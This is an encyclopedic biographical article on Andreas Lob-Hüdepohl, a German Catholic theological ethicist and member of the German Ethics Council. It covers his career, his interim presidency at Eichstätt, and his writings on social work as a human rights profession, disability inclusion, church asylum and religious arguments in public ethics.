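# Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl: Catholic Social Ethicist and Member of the German Ethics Council

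## Who is Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, and how did his career run?

Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, born in 1961, is a German Catholic lay theologian who has spent most of his career teaching ethics at a Berlin college for social workers. He led that college for twelve years and a Catholic university in Bavaria for two. In 2016 he joined the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions.

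Lob-Hüdepohl's subject is theological ethics, the academic study of right action within Christian theology, which Catholic faculties also call moral theology. Its scholars address much the same questions as moral philosophers, such as what we owe a dying person or what makes a welfare system fair, but they draw on scripture and church teaching as well as philosophical argument. German faculties often have a separate chair for Christian social ethics, which covers institutions and the economy. Lob-Hüdepohl took his doctorate in moral theology and holds a chair in theological ethics, but the Catholic news agency KNA introduced him in 2022 as a "Sozialethiker" (social ethicist), a reasonable description given what he writes about.

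The chair is at the Katholische Hochschule für Sozialwesen Berlin (KHSB), a Catholic university of applied sciences that trains people for social work and related professions. German universities of applied sciences prepare students for an occupation more than for research. Lob-Hüdepohl's students go on to work with families in trouble, disabled people or refugees, and many of their clients and colleagues will not share the college's faith. Most German professors of moral theology teach future priests, religion teachers and other theologians.

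The dates of his career are mostly easy to establish. The German Ethics Council publishes a curriculum vitae, and KrimDok's *Lob-Hüdepohl, Andreas 1961-*, an entry in a criminology library catalogue at Tübingen, has several of the dates to the day, partly because he filled in a questionnaire for it. (He has written about ageing and dying in prison, hence the criminologists.)

| Date | Post or degree |
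|---|---|
| 1979–1987 | Studies Catholic theology, philosophy and education at the University of Bonn |
| 1989–1991 | Doctoral scholarship from the Studienstiftung, a national foundation for gifted students |
| 1991–1996 | Research assistant, Seminar for Catholic Theology, Free University of Berlin |
| 1992 | Doctorate in moral theology, Bonn |
| 1 April 1996 | Professor of theological ethics, KHSB |
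| 1 October 1997 – 30 September 2009 | Rector of the KHSB |
| 1 October 2009 – 30 September 2011 | Interim president, Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt |
| 2012 | Visiting scholar, Loyola University Chicago |
| 1 October 2012 | Returns to his chair at the KHSB |
| 2013 | Fellow, Theological Research Seminar, University of Erfurt |
| 2014 | Managing director, Berlin Institute for Christian Ethics and Politics (ICEP) |
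| 2016 | Joins the German Ethics Council |

### The doctorate and the 1993 book

He had been in his Berlin job for a year when he finished his Bonn doctorate. In 1993 he published *Kommunikative Vernunft und theologische Ethik* ("Communicative Reason and Theological Ethics"), volume 47 in a series of studies in theological ethics. It is the only monograph in his *Liste der Publikationen*, which covers his writings up to 2023. The rest of that very long list consists of edited volumes, articles and interviews, so readers have to piece together his views from short texts.

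The book is almost certainly his doctoral thesis. KrimDok lists it under 1992, the year of his doctorate, while he dates it 1993. German doctoral candidates have to publish their theses, and a one-year gap between the examination and the printed book is normal. Neither record labels the book a thesis, though, so this is an inference.

"Communicative reason" is a term of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who set out the idea in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Suppose a nurse tells a man that he should not decide on his mother's treatment without asking her. On Habermas's account, the nurse makes three "validity claims" at once: that something is true (the mother can still answer), that something is right (the mother ought to have a say), and that the nurse means what she says. The son can challenge any of the three, and the nurse then owes him reasons. Habermas locates reason in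 this practice of giving and testing reasons, whereas earlier philosophers had located it in the individual mind. If the nurse instead threatens to call a lawyer to get her way, she is acting strategically, and may succeed without convincing the son.

Habermas and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel built a moral theory, discourse ethics, on this. Its basic principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where all may speak and nobody is coerced. As a test for reaching such agreement, Habermas adds that they must all be able to accept the consequences for each person's interests if everyone followed the norm.

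Discourse ethics would interest a Catholic moral theologian because its arguments don't depend on faith. "God forbids it" is a reason only for believers, but an atheist and a bishop can assess on the same terms the argument that no patient could agree to a rule letting relatives decide without consulting her. Catholic theologians had disagreed about whether to argue this way since at least 1971, when Alfons Auer claimed in *Autonome Moral und christlicher Glaube* that human reason can find moral norms without revelation. Auer thought faith gives people a motive for acting well and a standpoint from which to criticise what passes for reasonable. His opponents answered that Christian faith has moral content of its own, which is lost if theologians offer only what everyone could have worked out anyway. Discourse ethics gave Auer's side a procedure, so theologians who used it no longer had to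 rest everything on a disputed picture of human nature.

It also raised a difficulty for theology, which seems optional if the agreement of those affected is enough to justify a norm. Helmut Peukert, a Catholic theologian who took Habermas very seriously, had replied in 1976 that a community of discussion that includes everyone must include the dead, among them the victims of past injustice, and that no discussion among the living can make good what happened to them. Peukert held that talk of God begins with this problem. Another difficulty concerns people who cannot argue, such as infants or adults with severe cognitive disabilities. Somebody has to speak for them, and the theory needs an account of who may do so and how to check that they do it well.

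The title does not reveal Lob-Hüdepohl's position on these questions in 1993, but he remained concerned with them. The subtitle of his 2015 article on religious arguments in politics includes Habermas's word for a validity claim (Geltungsanspruch), and in 2018 he published an essay on what justice requires for children and disabled people who are considered unable to speak for themselves.

### Two years as interim president in Eichstätt

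He became rector of the KHSB at 36, eighteen months after his appointment as professor, and stayed in the post until he moved to Bavaria in 2009. The Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt was then in a long fight over who got to choose its president.

The fight had started the year before, when the university's professors picked Ulrich Hemel, a business executive who had done academic work on the religious education of children, and the bishop of Eichstätt, Gregor Maria Hanke, refused to appoint him. According to *Catholic College Clash* (2008), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, Hanke objected that Hemel had never been a full professor and had no recent scholarly publications. Students and senior professors attacked "unprecedented" church interference in an open letter, and two senior academics resigned. Hanke also suspended the head of administration and brought in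 two outsiders, the sociologist Rudolf Fisch and the historian Gert Melville, to run the university.

The university's structure made a clash like this likely. Its roughly 4,500 students did not have to be Catholic, and most studied ordinary subjects such as business or the sciences. The state of Bavaria paid most of the budget and the bishops about 15 per cent, yet the bishop had a veto over the top appointment. The professors considered the dispute a matter of academic freedom, while the bishops thought a church institution should look like one. DW noted that nobody had raised a doctrinal issue, although Reinhard Marx, the archbishop of Munich, had indicated that the bishops wanted a more Catholic "character".

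A second attempt to fill the post also failed. In May 2009 the university elected the theologian Reinhard Hütter, but he never took office because his contract talks with the foundation that owns the university broke down, according to a chronology in *Impulsgeber und Vordenker* (Schneider, 2015), a report for the regional newspaper Donaukurier. In June Hanke, as chair of the foundation's board, appointed Lob-Hüdepohl.

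So the bishop gave him the job without an election, and it was provisional from the start. The Council's curriculum vitae lists him only as "President", but according to Agora's *Vater, Mutter, Kind* (2009), an issue of the university's magazine, he took office on 1 October 2009 as interim president for two years and hoped to return to the KHSB afterwards. (The same issue has Fisch in charge since June 2008, whereas DW gave 1 July as the starting date.) He already knew the university, having sat since 2007 on its Hochschulrat, the council that elects the president.

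As interim president, Lob-Hüdepohl wrote to the university's members that he did not want to put off its strategic development until after a regular election, and proposed starting at once. The clearest result was the growth in student numbers. In the winter term of 2010–11, about 320 more new students enrolled than a year earlier, a rise of over 30 per cent, according to Agora's *Von der Sprache zur Schrift* (2011). The university had opened new programmes in psychology and in education and had added places in popular subjects such as social work and journalism. In December 2010 he agreed with Bavaria's science minister and the foundation to add another 120 places for first-year students, in return for up to €3.31 million over three years from the state and the bishops. Bavaria needed the places because it was shortening its grammar schools by a year and expected a double cohort of school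 leavers in 2011.

He also committed the university to sustainability in its teaching, research and daily operations, including a letter to all staff about power strips that switch off.

The president is also the magazine's publisher, which is a reason to treat its cheerful tone with some caution, but the enrolment figures are specific enough to take seriously. In a survey reported in the same issue, 85 per cent of Eichstätt's students gave top marks to their access to lecturers, compared with 60 per cent nationally, though a small university with small classes would probably have scored well under any president.

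On 1 October 2010 Marx, as chair of the Bavarian bishops' conference, took over from Hanke as the university's chancellor and as chair of the foundation's board. Lob-Hüdepohl publicly welcomed this as a sign that the university would carry more weight with the bishops. Schneider notes that Marx's board asked for a development plan by the end of 2013, with savings of €1.5 million. Marx also reopened the question of the university's Catholic profile. At a university ceremony that autumn, he suggested that philosophy and theology might play a larger part and that economists and social scientists might make more use of Catholic social teaching, but he conceded that nobody could simply decree such a profile. Some academics were uneasy. When the Donaukurier asked him about their fears a year later, in *Das katholische Profil ist kein Hindernis* (2011), Marx replied that the fears surprised him,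 since Europe's universities had come out of the church.

Despite any hopes he had in 2009 of returning to Berlin, Lob-Hüdepohl stood for a full term, but he lost. On 26 May 2011 the Hochschulrat, made up of eight elected senate members and seven outsiders, gave Richard Schenk ten of its fifteen votes in the first ballot, according to Agora's *Frühes Christentum im Originalton* (2011). Schenk was a Californian Dominican friar and a professor in Berkeley. Peter Beer, the deputy chair of the foundation's board, called both men strong candidates and thanked Lob-Hüdepohl for leading the university out of "a very difficult situation". Asked that December whether the election had gone the way he wanted, Marx said that both candidates had been electable, which the interviewer called a diplomatic answer.

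Neither Beer nor Marx explained the result. The university's own council voted, and more than half of the voters came from the university's senate. Lob-Hüdepohl's interim term ended on the agreed date, after the full two years. The evidence does not support reading the result as a verdict on his theology or as the bishops getting the priest they wanted.

Later events suggest that the trouble lay more with the institution than with whoever ran it. Schenk resigned in 2014, officially for health reasons. When only one candidate remained to succeed him, Marx stopped the procedure and installed Gabriele Gien as interim president. By Schneider's chronology, this was the third interim leadership in seven years. The chair of the Hochschulrat and four other members resigned. The foundation adopted new election rules only in July 2015, and these involved the church much earlier in the process so that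 it would not have to object at the end.

### Back in Berlin

Lob-Hüdepohl went to Loyola University Chicago, a Jesuit university, as a visiting scholar in 2012 and returned to his KHSB chair on 1 October of that year. The Erfurt fellowship followed in 2013.

In 2014 he became managing director of the Berliner Institut für christliche Ethik und Politik (ICEP), which works on Christian ethics and its bearing on politics. A short biography in Agora had described him in 2009 as a founding member of the institute and a member of the Central Committee of German Catholics, the national body of lay Catholics. He has not run another university. Since 2012 he has divided his work among his chair, the institute, advisory bodies and regular articles, with the ethics of social work and disability as constant themes.

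It is uncertain whether he still teaches in 2026. KrimDok lists him as holding the KHSB chair as of November 2023, and the Catholic Academy in Bavaria's undated speaker profile, *Prof. Dr Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl*, also lists him with that professorship. He turned 65 in January 2026, around the age when German professors retire, so he may have become emeritus since the 2023 entry.

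## What does he argue about social work, disability and migration?

The social workers Lob-Hüdepohl has taught at the KHSB go on to jobs in which they answer to both an agency and its clients. The agency expects them to apply its rules and stay within budget, while the client wants help or wants to be left in peace. German textbooks call this the double mandate. In the 1990s the Swiss theorist Silvia Staub-Bernasconi added a third mandate, which the profession gives itself based on its expertise and on human rights. She took the phrase "human rights profession" from a manual for schools of social work, which came out of a 1992 campaign by the international social work associations in connection with the United Nations.

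Lob-Hüdepohl adopted the idea that social work is a human rights profession and published an article on the ethics of such work in 2003. He applied the term to work with refugees in 2004 and to Caritas's disability services in 2014.

### Social work as a human rights profession

Lob-Hüdepohl sets out his reasoning most clearly in *Recht und Ethik* (2010), a four-page article on law and ethics in social work. He starts from the premise that moral convictions are part of all social work, including its agencies and the statutes behind them, so none of it is neutral. Some of these convictions are bad for clients, so the profession needs a test for judging them. He bases this test on clients' human rights, their claims to a life in dignity, with self-respect, self-determination and ties to other people. Ethics then has the critical task of rejecting convictions that conflict with those claims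 and the constructive task of justifying norms that advance them.

An obvious objection is that Germany already has laws for this, passed by an elected parliament, whereas social workers are unelected. Lob-Hüdepohl knows the objection from practice. He writes that in almost every case discussion, the participants first try to settle the matter by looking up the statute and its commentaries. He also grants much of the objection. A moral norm works only if the person acting accepts it, but a court can enforce a law against someone who disagrees. He gives the example of a legal guardian who must by law respect his ward's wishes, even if he still thinks he knows what is best for her.

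But the guardian cannot simply read his duties off the page. The civil code, as it then stood, told him to follow the ward's wishes unless they ran counter to her welfare or he could not reasonably be expected to comply, and to discuss important matters with her first. He still has to judge what counts as important and what he can reasonably be expected to do. He can discuss a matter in a way that convinces her or in a way that talks her round. And he has to judge her welfare as she sees it, though he can only do so through his own picture of her life. (Germany rewrote this provision in 2023 and gave wishes more weight. Guardians now have to judge whether a wish puts the person in serious danger and whether she can recognise that, so the need for judgement has moved without going away.)

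Lob-Hüdepohl makes the same point about officials. Civil service law required them to act impartially, justly and with regard to the common good. He argues that a duty of obedience would have been enough if their work consisted only of carrying out instructions. He thought the offices administering Hartz IV, the unemployment benefit reform of 2005, had neglected this. They judged all claimants by the same standard and pried into their private lives, a practice he calls "Verfolgungsbetreuung", roughly "care by pursuit".

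Finally, he argues that social workers have a special duty to speak out in public about the harm bad statutes do, usually through their professional associations or employers. He follows Habermas, for whom citizens are free under the law only if they can also regard themselves as its authors. Social workers have to obey the statutes that govern their work, but as citizens they also help to write them, and they know better than most people what a bad statute does to a family.

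This is a fair answer to the charge that social workers would be setting themselves above parliament. But it is less help to a client whom a bad law is harming now, since a campaign to amend the law may take years.

The social workers' professional association, DBSH, accepted the basic claim. Its code of ethics, *Berufsethik 2014*, derives its principles from the statement that social work is a human rights profession for ethical reasons. Scholars remain divided. Müller-Hermann and Becker-Lenz (2013) call the claim "(too) high" in the subtitle of *Die Soziale Arbeit als "Menschenrechtsprofession"*, and six years later Eberlei and Neuhoff (2019) still described a live dispute in *Soziale Arbeit als Menschenrechtsprofession*. In *Menschenrechte als integraler Bestandteil*, Mührel distinguishes between human rights as the foundation of social work and as a critical corrective to it. Lob-Hüdepohl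 wants both, as the two jobs he gives ethics show. The corrective is much easier to defend. Social workers can cite a client's right to privacy to stop a humiliating home visit, but they can't work out from it how to run a parenting course.

Critics who draw on the postcolonial theorist Gayatri Spivak have a different worry, that experts who define clients' rights without asking them may still end up telling them what to do, only in nobler language. In *People first* (2013), an article on the "mandate question" in moral philosophy, Lob-Hüdepohl asked whom a social worker serves. The title suggests his answer and is also the name of a self-advocacy movement of people with learning disabilities. He has continued to write on the subject, and IxTheo, a bibliography of theology, lists among his newest publications one on successful care in professional relationships and another on self-representation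 and advocacy in social services. Neither appears in his own publication list, so they probably date from 2024 or 2025.

The largest publication from this work is *Ethik Sozialer Arbeit* (2007), a handbook he edited with the ethicist Walter Lesch. Lob-Hüdepohl wrote or co-wrote six of its chapters, about 165 pages, on subjects including psychiatry, work with families and the ethics of organisations. Social workers have power over people who often cannot walk away. Dolsdorf's *Menschenrechte als Bezugsrahmen ethischer Reflexionen von Sozialarbeitshandeln* cites the handbook among the works that made ethical reflection on that power more prominent in the field.

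### B:ERGO, a procedure for hard cases

In *Erkunden* (2017), Lob-Hüdepohl proposed the "Berlin model", B:ERGO, for ethics consultations in social work. Hospitals had long held such consultations, in which staff discuss a difficult case in a fixed order, but social work had little of the kind. ERGO stands for Erkunden, Rechtfertigen, Gestalten and Organisieren (exploring, justifying, shaping and organising).

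In *Dilemma und Dissens*, the philosopher Volker Dieringer describes the first three steps in detail. In his account, the group begins by trying to understand everyone involved, whatever the quality of their arguments. It also asks whether the conflict is a moral one at all, or a misunderstanding or power struggle that people present as one. When it turns to justifying, only arguments count, whoever makes them. The group tests them, works out what kind of conflict it has and agrees on a proposal. Shaping means planning how to put the proposal into practice. Dieringer leaves out organising, which presumably concerns what the institution has to change so that such discussions happen regularly and lead to results.

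Lob-Hüdepohl bases these arguments on discourse ethics. An action must respect each person affected as an end in themselves, and it must follow norms that could hold for everyone. Discussion on Habermas's terms determines what this means in a given case. An old problem in discourse ethics is what is owed to people who cannot argue. His practical answer is that professionals must also act as advocates, speaking unselfishly for people who cannot yet, can no longer or never could speak for themselves.

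In an invented example, Mr K., who is 74 and of sound mind, lives in a flat full of newspapers and rubbish. He has sent the social worker away twice. The neighbours are afraid of a fire.

- **Exploring.** The team learns that the last helpers threw out his late wife's letters, which explains a lot of the refusal. It also learns that the landlord would like the flat back, so not all of the landlord's concern is moral. A real conflict remains, because the stove stands among piles of paper.
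- **Justifying.** "Clear any flat that others find unbearable" fails as a general rule, since most people would not accept it for themselves. "Never act against a competent adult's wishes" fails too, because the neighbours could die. The team weighs his freedom against their safety and proposes to clear the stove and the way out and leave everything else alone.
- **Shaping.** The one colleague he tolerates makes the offer. He sorts the papers himself, and the team agrees beforehand when it would call the fire authority.
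- **Organising.** The service drops its practice of closing a file after two refusals and sets a monthly slot for cases like this.

The group can work from a fixed list of criteria or instead look at the case through several ethical theories, which may lead to different verdicts.

Dieringer thinks the model fails where people would need it most. He uses the philosopher Stephan Sellmaier's definition of a moral dilemma, which is in essence that, within one moral theory, a person must do A and must do B but cannot do both, and neither duty outranks the other. Lob-Hüdepohl recommends weighing the goods at stake. But if the weighing favours one duty, that duty did outrank the other and there was no true dilemma. If the weighing ends in a tie, the method can't help the person choose. In Mr K.'s case the weighing works because a fire in a block of flats is so much worse than an unwelcome visit.

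Dieringer finds Lob-Hüdepohl's view of this slightly unclear. Lob-Hüdepohl requires weighing even when the goods seem equal, yet he says that weighing does not dissolve a dilemma and calls such choices "tragic decisions". The second point is probably the better guide to his view, since he used "Tragische Entscheidungen" again as the title of a 2020 essay on the pandemic. On this view, weighing helps people choose responsibly, but they may still wrong someone.

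Another of Dieringer's objections is harder to meet. People in a meeting may disagree because they hold different moral theories. A strict utilitarian, who counts only total welfare, may not accept that each person is an end in themselves. B:ERGO assumes that principle, so it cannot settle the dispute. Dieringer would open the principles themselves to debate. That is consistent, but a team that has to decide about Mr K. soon will probably prefer a model that starts from human dignity. Lob-Hüdepohl's publications up to 2023 include no article in reply.

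The model has seen some use in teaching and in the literature. Steinkamp, a KHSB colleague with long experience of ethics consultation in hospitals, names it as a basis for bringing such consultation into social work. Petereit (2026), in *Ethik-Fallberatung als Möglichkeit strukturierter Reflexion ethischer Herausforderungen im Gesundheits- und Sozialwesen*, counts it among the few successful attempts to do this.

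### Disability: the imperfect and the right to take part

Between 2001 and 2006 Lob-Hüdepohl wrote several essays against "disabling images" ("behindernde Bilder") of "damaged" life. The phrase plays on *behindert*, the German word for disabled, which literally means "hindered", to suggest that such images are part of what hinders disabled people. In one essay he asks whether disability is a "minus variant" or a normal variant of human life. In another, on "valuing the imperfect" (2002), he objects to the certainties of "Biopolitik", the German term for policy on matters such as embryo research and prenatal testing.

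In June 2002 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a doctor liable for a child's maintenance because she had missed severe malformations during the pregnancy. Lob-Hüdepohl responded in 2003 with "Kind als Schaden?" ("A child as damage?") and a shorter piece headed "Disability unwanted!" The courts had reasoned that the damage is the cost of raising the child, not the child, and that refusing the money would leave the family poorer without making anyone respect their son or daughter more. To defeat this strong argument, a critic has to show some other way for the family to get help. Lob-Hüdepohl's 2007 essay on what society owes severely disabled people and their families suggests that he would look to public support as a right, so that no one needs to prove that a birth was a mistake.

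Lob-Hüdepohl argues that inclusion is a human right. His legal basis is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force in Germany since 2009, which treats disability as the result of an impairment meeting barriers. The Convention commits states to inclusion, which means that schools, workplaces and other institutions must change so that disabled people can take part without first having to adapt. He also argues from premises he uses for social work, that every person has dignity as an end in themselves and that this dignity includes a claim to live among others. Institutions often block this claim, through stairs or admission rules, where the impairment alone would not. He concludes that whoever runs an institution owes disabled people these changes, and that disabled people need not be grateful for them.

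The churches run many of these institutions, so Lob-Hüdepohl has written on inclusion in Catholic schools, in parish life and in the hiring policy of church welfare organisations. In 2013 he wrote on a "right to intimacy" for disabled people, an awkward subject for Catholic homes. He and the Protestant theologian Johannes Eurich have edited the book series *Behinderung – Theologie – Kirche* since 2011. The first volume was on the inclusive church, and later ones deal with grief among people with learning disabilities, disability in the reading of the Bible, and church social work under the Nazis.

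In 2018 Lob-Hüdepohl and the pastoral theologian Ottmar Fuchs exchanged articles on inclusion in the journal *Lebendige Seelsorge*. Lob-Hüdepohl titled his reply "Auch eine Frage geschuldeter Solidarität" ("Also a question of owed solidarity"). The "also" is sensible, because rights can't secure everything that inclusion involves. A parish can have a duty to build a ramp, but nobody can have an enforceable duty to sit next to the man who uses it, or to like him. Lob-Hüdepohl can concede that some of what makes a person belong is a gift and still insist that the ramp, the sign-language interpreter and the seat on the parish council are owed.

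### Dense autonomy

Rights of this sort usually protect people's choices, but some people can choose very little. Lob-Hüdepohl called autonomy the "heart chamber" of the social professions in 2016, and in 2019 he published an essay on "dichte Autonomie", dense or thick autonomy. Its subtitle describes practical acts of self-determination as "theonomous" manifestations of human beings as ends in themselves who give themselves their own law.

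That phrase combines several ideas. Self-determination, in the everyday sense, is deciding where to live or what to eat. Self-legislation is Kant's idea that a rational being binds itself to moral law. Being an end in oneself is a status a person has regardless of ability. On a thin account of autonomy, all that matters about a decision is whether the person was informed and competent. On the dense account, the decision matters because it shows something about the person that was already there. For example, a woman with severe cognitive disabilities who pushes a spoon away may fail every test of competence, but her carer would still have reason to treat the gesture as her own will and not as a feeding problem.

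"Theonomous" means grounded in God's law. Franz Böckle, who taught moral theology in Bonn when Lob-Hüdepohl was a student there, had argued that this is compatible with human autonomy, because God wants people to find moral norms by their own reason. A secular reader can drop the word and keep most of the account, but then needs something other than Lob-Hüdepohl's theology to explain why someone who will never set moral norms for herself is an end in herself. Dieringer notes that the B:ERGO paper leaves open whether people have dignity because they are ends in themselves or the other way round. In a 2023 essay on dignity, Lob-Hüdepohl returned to the relation between the two ideas and added belonging as a further element.

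### Church asylum and life without papers

A parish that takes in someone facing deportation gives them "church asylum". *Kirchenasyl*, an information page from Saxony's parliament, explains that the term has no legal force and that parishes take in hardship cases for a limited time so that the authorities can look for a defensible solution. By custom, police generally refrain from entering.

Lob-Hüdepohl asked who is responsible for church asylum in a talk to a national meeting of church asylum groups in the 1990s, titled "The individual? The congregation? The whole church?", and returned to the question in a 2003 handbook. Criminal lawyers assign responsibility to individuals. Radtke and Radtke (1997), in *"Kirchenasyl" und die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Mitgliedern des Kirchenvorstandes*, argue that members of a parish board who grant shelter are accessories to the foreigner's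 offence, although they can in principle plead necessity as an excuse.

Lob-Hüdepohl's *Theol. eth. Bemerkungen zu Kirchenasyl* (2014), the slides for a talk, sets out his moral argument for church asylum. He argues that sheltering asylum seekers who are about to be deported and are in danger of life and limb is emergency aid, which anyone may give when danger is imminent. The church gives this aid as part of a civil society that defends everyone's basic rights, but it has no power to grant residence. The shelter is therefore temporary, and its aim is to have the state grant legally binding asylum. He concludes that church asylum is neither outside the law nor a law of its own. He calls it "rechtsbehilflich", a play on *Rechtsbehelf*, the German for a legal remedy.

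The parish is thus responsible for the rescue and the state for the decision. This may be why he dismisses as absurd a proposal by the Bavarian politician Günther Beckstein to give the churches their own quota of refugees. Under a quota, the churches would have had to make immigration decisions themselves.

Almost nothing in his argument for church asylum depends on religion, so a secular group such as a trade union could also use it to justify sheltering people. He does add that the church is a "sign and instrument" of God's liberating action, but he offers this as a reason for Christians to help, not as a claim to special privilege. Stahl (2023), in *Kirchenasyl im säkularisierten Verfassungsstaat*, instead defends church asylum by appealing to the constitutional rights of religious communities, which a trade union could not invoke.

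Opponents reply that courts and officials have usually examined these cases already, and that a parish which disagrees is substituting its own judgement for theirs. Lob-Hüdepohl can answer that the parish only asks the state to look again. A 2015 agreement between the churches and the federal migration office fits this answer well. Under its procedure, which Bohm examines in *Kirchenasyl unter der BAMF-Kirchen-Vereinbarung*, parishes submit a dossier on each case.

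But practice has since moved away from his model. Many cases now concern people whom Germany wants to send to another EU country under the Dublin rules, which make one member state responsible for each asylum claim. If the transfer deadline passes, Germany has to hear the claim. The Flüchtlingsrat Schleswig-Holstein, a refugee support organisation, says parishes got used to stays of a few months until the deadline ran out, whereas earlier cases sometimes meant years of legal struggle. It wants the movement to rethink its work under the EU's new asylum system. From the opposite side, a letter published by the CDU-Fraktion Schleswig-Holstein (2025), the Christian Democrats in the state parliament, accepts that parishes weigh their decisions carefully and that quiet toleration would be preferable, but demands a fundamental debate because the practice has changed.

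They have a point, because waiting for a deadline to pass is not much like asking the state to reconsider, and an overcrowded reception centre in another EU country is not always a danger to life and limb. Lob-Hüdepohl's argument still covers a sick man who would end up on the street there, but it does not cover, and was never meant to cover, everyone a parish might want to help.

Other migrants have no case pending because the authorities don't know they exist. In 2009 Lob-Hüdepohl wrote a chapter on human rights "in illegality" for *Bildung für junge Flüchtlinge – ein Menschenrecht*, a volume on schooling for young refugees that he edited with Lothar Krappmann and two colleagues. People have human rights whether or not they have papers, but at the time German residence law obliged public bodies to report anyone they found to be in the country illegally. Parents who enrolled a child at a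 state school risked having the whole family deported. A social worker in a public office could face the same duty to report. The double mandate is harshest in this situation, because following the agency's rule would defeat the client's purpose in coming. Children did not decide to enter the country, so the common objection that such rights reward illegal entry is weak in their case. In 2011 the Bundestag exempted schools and nurseries from the duty to report.

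## What has he done for Catholic bodies, and how does he think a theologian should argue in public?

Two national bodies speak for Germany's Catholics. The Bishops' Conference (Deutsche Bischofskonferenz) is the assembly of the bishops, who have authority to teach and to make church law. The Central Committee of German Catholics (Zentralkomitee der deutschen Katholiken, ZdK) represents the laity. Diocesan councils and Catholic associations send most of its members, and the others are elected individually. The ZdK has no power over doctrine or church law, but it can criticise government bills and bishops. In *Synodalität* (2024), the ZdK describes itself as independent in the positions it takes, though it coordinates with the Bishops' Conference at decisive points.

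Lob-Hüdepohl has written for both bodies, but his known offices have been on the lay side or in reform bodies that the two set up together.

### Offices and commissioned texts

On 17 March 2016 the Bundestag appointed him to the German Ethics Council. According to the ZdK's press release of the same day, *Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl in Deutschen Ethikrat berufen* (2016), the lay council of the Berlin archdiocese had sent him to the ZdK, and he belonged to its main committee. The ZdK's president, Thomas Sternberg, was pleased that someone "from our ranks" had got the seat.

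By then he had spent years writing for the ZdK. In 2007 Lob-Hüdepohl introduced the draft of its declaration on living and dying with dignity, though the declaration itself is the ZdK's, not his. He also presented the ZdK's view on patients who can no longer consent in a book on end-of-life care.

He wrote three contributions to the bishops' 2019 guide to pastoral work with disabled people. They are an introduction, written with the deafblind deacon Peter Hepp, and two chapters of his own, one on how disabled people discover their sexuality and one on jobs and volunteering. He had also written for the bishops' guides on marriage and family in 2007 and 2008. None of this required a standing post. His German Ethics Council profile lists the ZdK and five scholarly or professional societies but no position with the Bishops' Conference, though the profile is short and may omit one.

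He has also taken part in the Synodal Path (Synodaler Weg), which the bishops and the ZdK started together in 2019 in response to the sexual abuse scandal. The Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2023) dates this reform project from 2019 to 2023. Four working groups drafted texts on power in the church, the life of priests, women in church offices, and sexuality and partnership, and an assembly voted on them. The Synodaler Weg's *Erste Synodalversammlung in Frankfurt* (2020), the handbook for the first meeting, lists Lob-Hüdepohl as a ZdK member in his own right. Someone else now represented the Berlin council. (The list also has Bishop Hanke of Eichstätt and Ulrich Hemel, whom Hanke had refused to appoint as university president. They presumably had things to talk about.)

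Members of the assembly had equal votes and took no instructions from the bodies that had sent them. But a resolution needed the support of two thirds of all members present and two thirds of the bishops present. In September 2022 the main text on sexual ethics failed because only about 61 per cent of the bishops supported it, although more than 80 per cent of the assembly did. Even a resolution that passed had no legal force, and each bishop remained free to make law and teach as before.

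The Synodaler Weg's *Synodaler Ausschuss Mitglieder* (2025) also lists Lob-Hüdepohl among the 70 members of its follow-up body, the Synodal Committee. The committee met for the fifth and last time in November 2025, and its main business was the statutes of a planned Synodal Conference, according to the ZdK's *Synodaler Ausschuss kommt in Fulda zusammen* (2025).

### What a religious argument may claim

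When Sternberg congratulated Lob-Hüdepohl in 2016, he added that Lob-Hüdepohl's work on the Council would be based on the Christian view of the human being. Many Germans do not hold that view, and the Council advises a parliament that legislates for all of them. Lob-Hüdepohl had addressed this problem in a January 2002 lecture to professors in Berlin, which ICEP published in 2009 as *Das Ethische und das Religiöse*.

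The lecture responded to a speech that Habermas had given three months earlier. Habermas, who calls himself religiously unmusical, had said that secular societies might still need what religious traditions can express. His example was the biblical idea that God made human beings in his image. He said that even nonbelievers can understand what this means, which is that God creates free beings and remains wholly different from them. By contrast, he argued, someone who picks another person's genes to suit his own taste is a fellow human being, and he may destroy the equality on which the freedom of both depends.

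Lob-Hüdepohl reports that the speech caught many theologians off guard. For years they had left everything religious out of what they said in commissions and councils, because they feared that people would take them for fundamentalists and stop listening.

He thinks they were half right. He argues that a norm meant to bind everyone needs reasons everyone can examine, and that the church may offer its moral views but cannot demand obedience to them. He quotes his Bonn teacher Franz Böckle, who held that Christians have no "special morality" to lecture the world about. As evidence, he cites the Ten Commandments. He paraphrases the one on coveting as a ban on taking the basis of your neighbour's livelihood, even by legal tricks, and asks who would seriously dispute it.

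But he calls the theologians' silence about religion a disastrous error, because he thinks any one person's judgement is too narrow and one-sided to establish what is right. In his view, people have to compare perspectives, each of which contains fragments of the truth. He finds this idea in the Latin word for conscience, *conscientia*, which he reads as knowing something together. If theologians drop their own perspective before the discussion starts, the others lose a fragment they may not get from anyone else.

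In a footnote he explains how much weight such a contribution can carry. Some arguments are compelling, and some are incoherent and fail. Specifically religious arguments usually fall in between, among those he calls "triftig", roughly "telling". They must be consistent, must not conflict with reason, and must make sense to people who don't already accept the whole creed. A telling argument deserves a hearing, but a listener can understand it and still reject it.

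His best example is about dying. He argues that modern medicine tends to treat dying as the progressive failure of bodily functions. Doctors may then fight to preserve every function no matter what, while patients come to see themselves as a useless expense and want to die before they burden anyone. In the Bible, a human life is a story with God from beginning to end, and it stays unfinished throughout. On that view, dying is still part of living and often full of relationships. Lob-Hüdepohl concludes that doctors should aim at the well-being the patient actually experiences, which also requires company, trust and pleasant surroundings. He adds that this holds whether or not one hopes for resurrection, so an atheist could accept the conclusion too.

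The argument works less well for embryos. From the same biblical picture he infers that nobody is more or less human at different stages of life, so he rejects any graded protection of embryos and calls taking stem cells from them the killing of full human life. But people who favour graded protection doubt that an early embryo is yet a human being in the sense that matters, and a picture of human life as a whole does not establish when that life begins. To establish this he relies on Kant, who dated parents' duties from procreation. He also admits that until the nineteenth century most Catholic thinkers believed an embryo became fully human in stages. On his own scale the religious part of this argument is telling at most, but he states the conclusion as though it were compelling.

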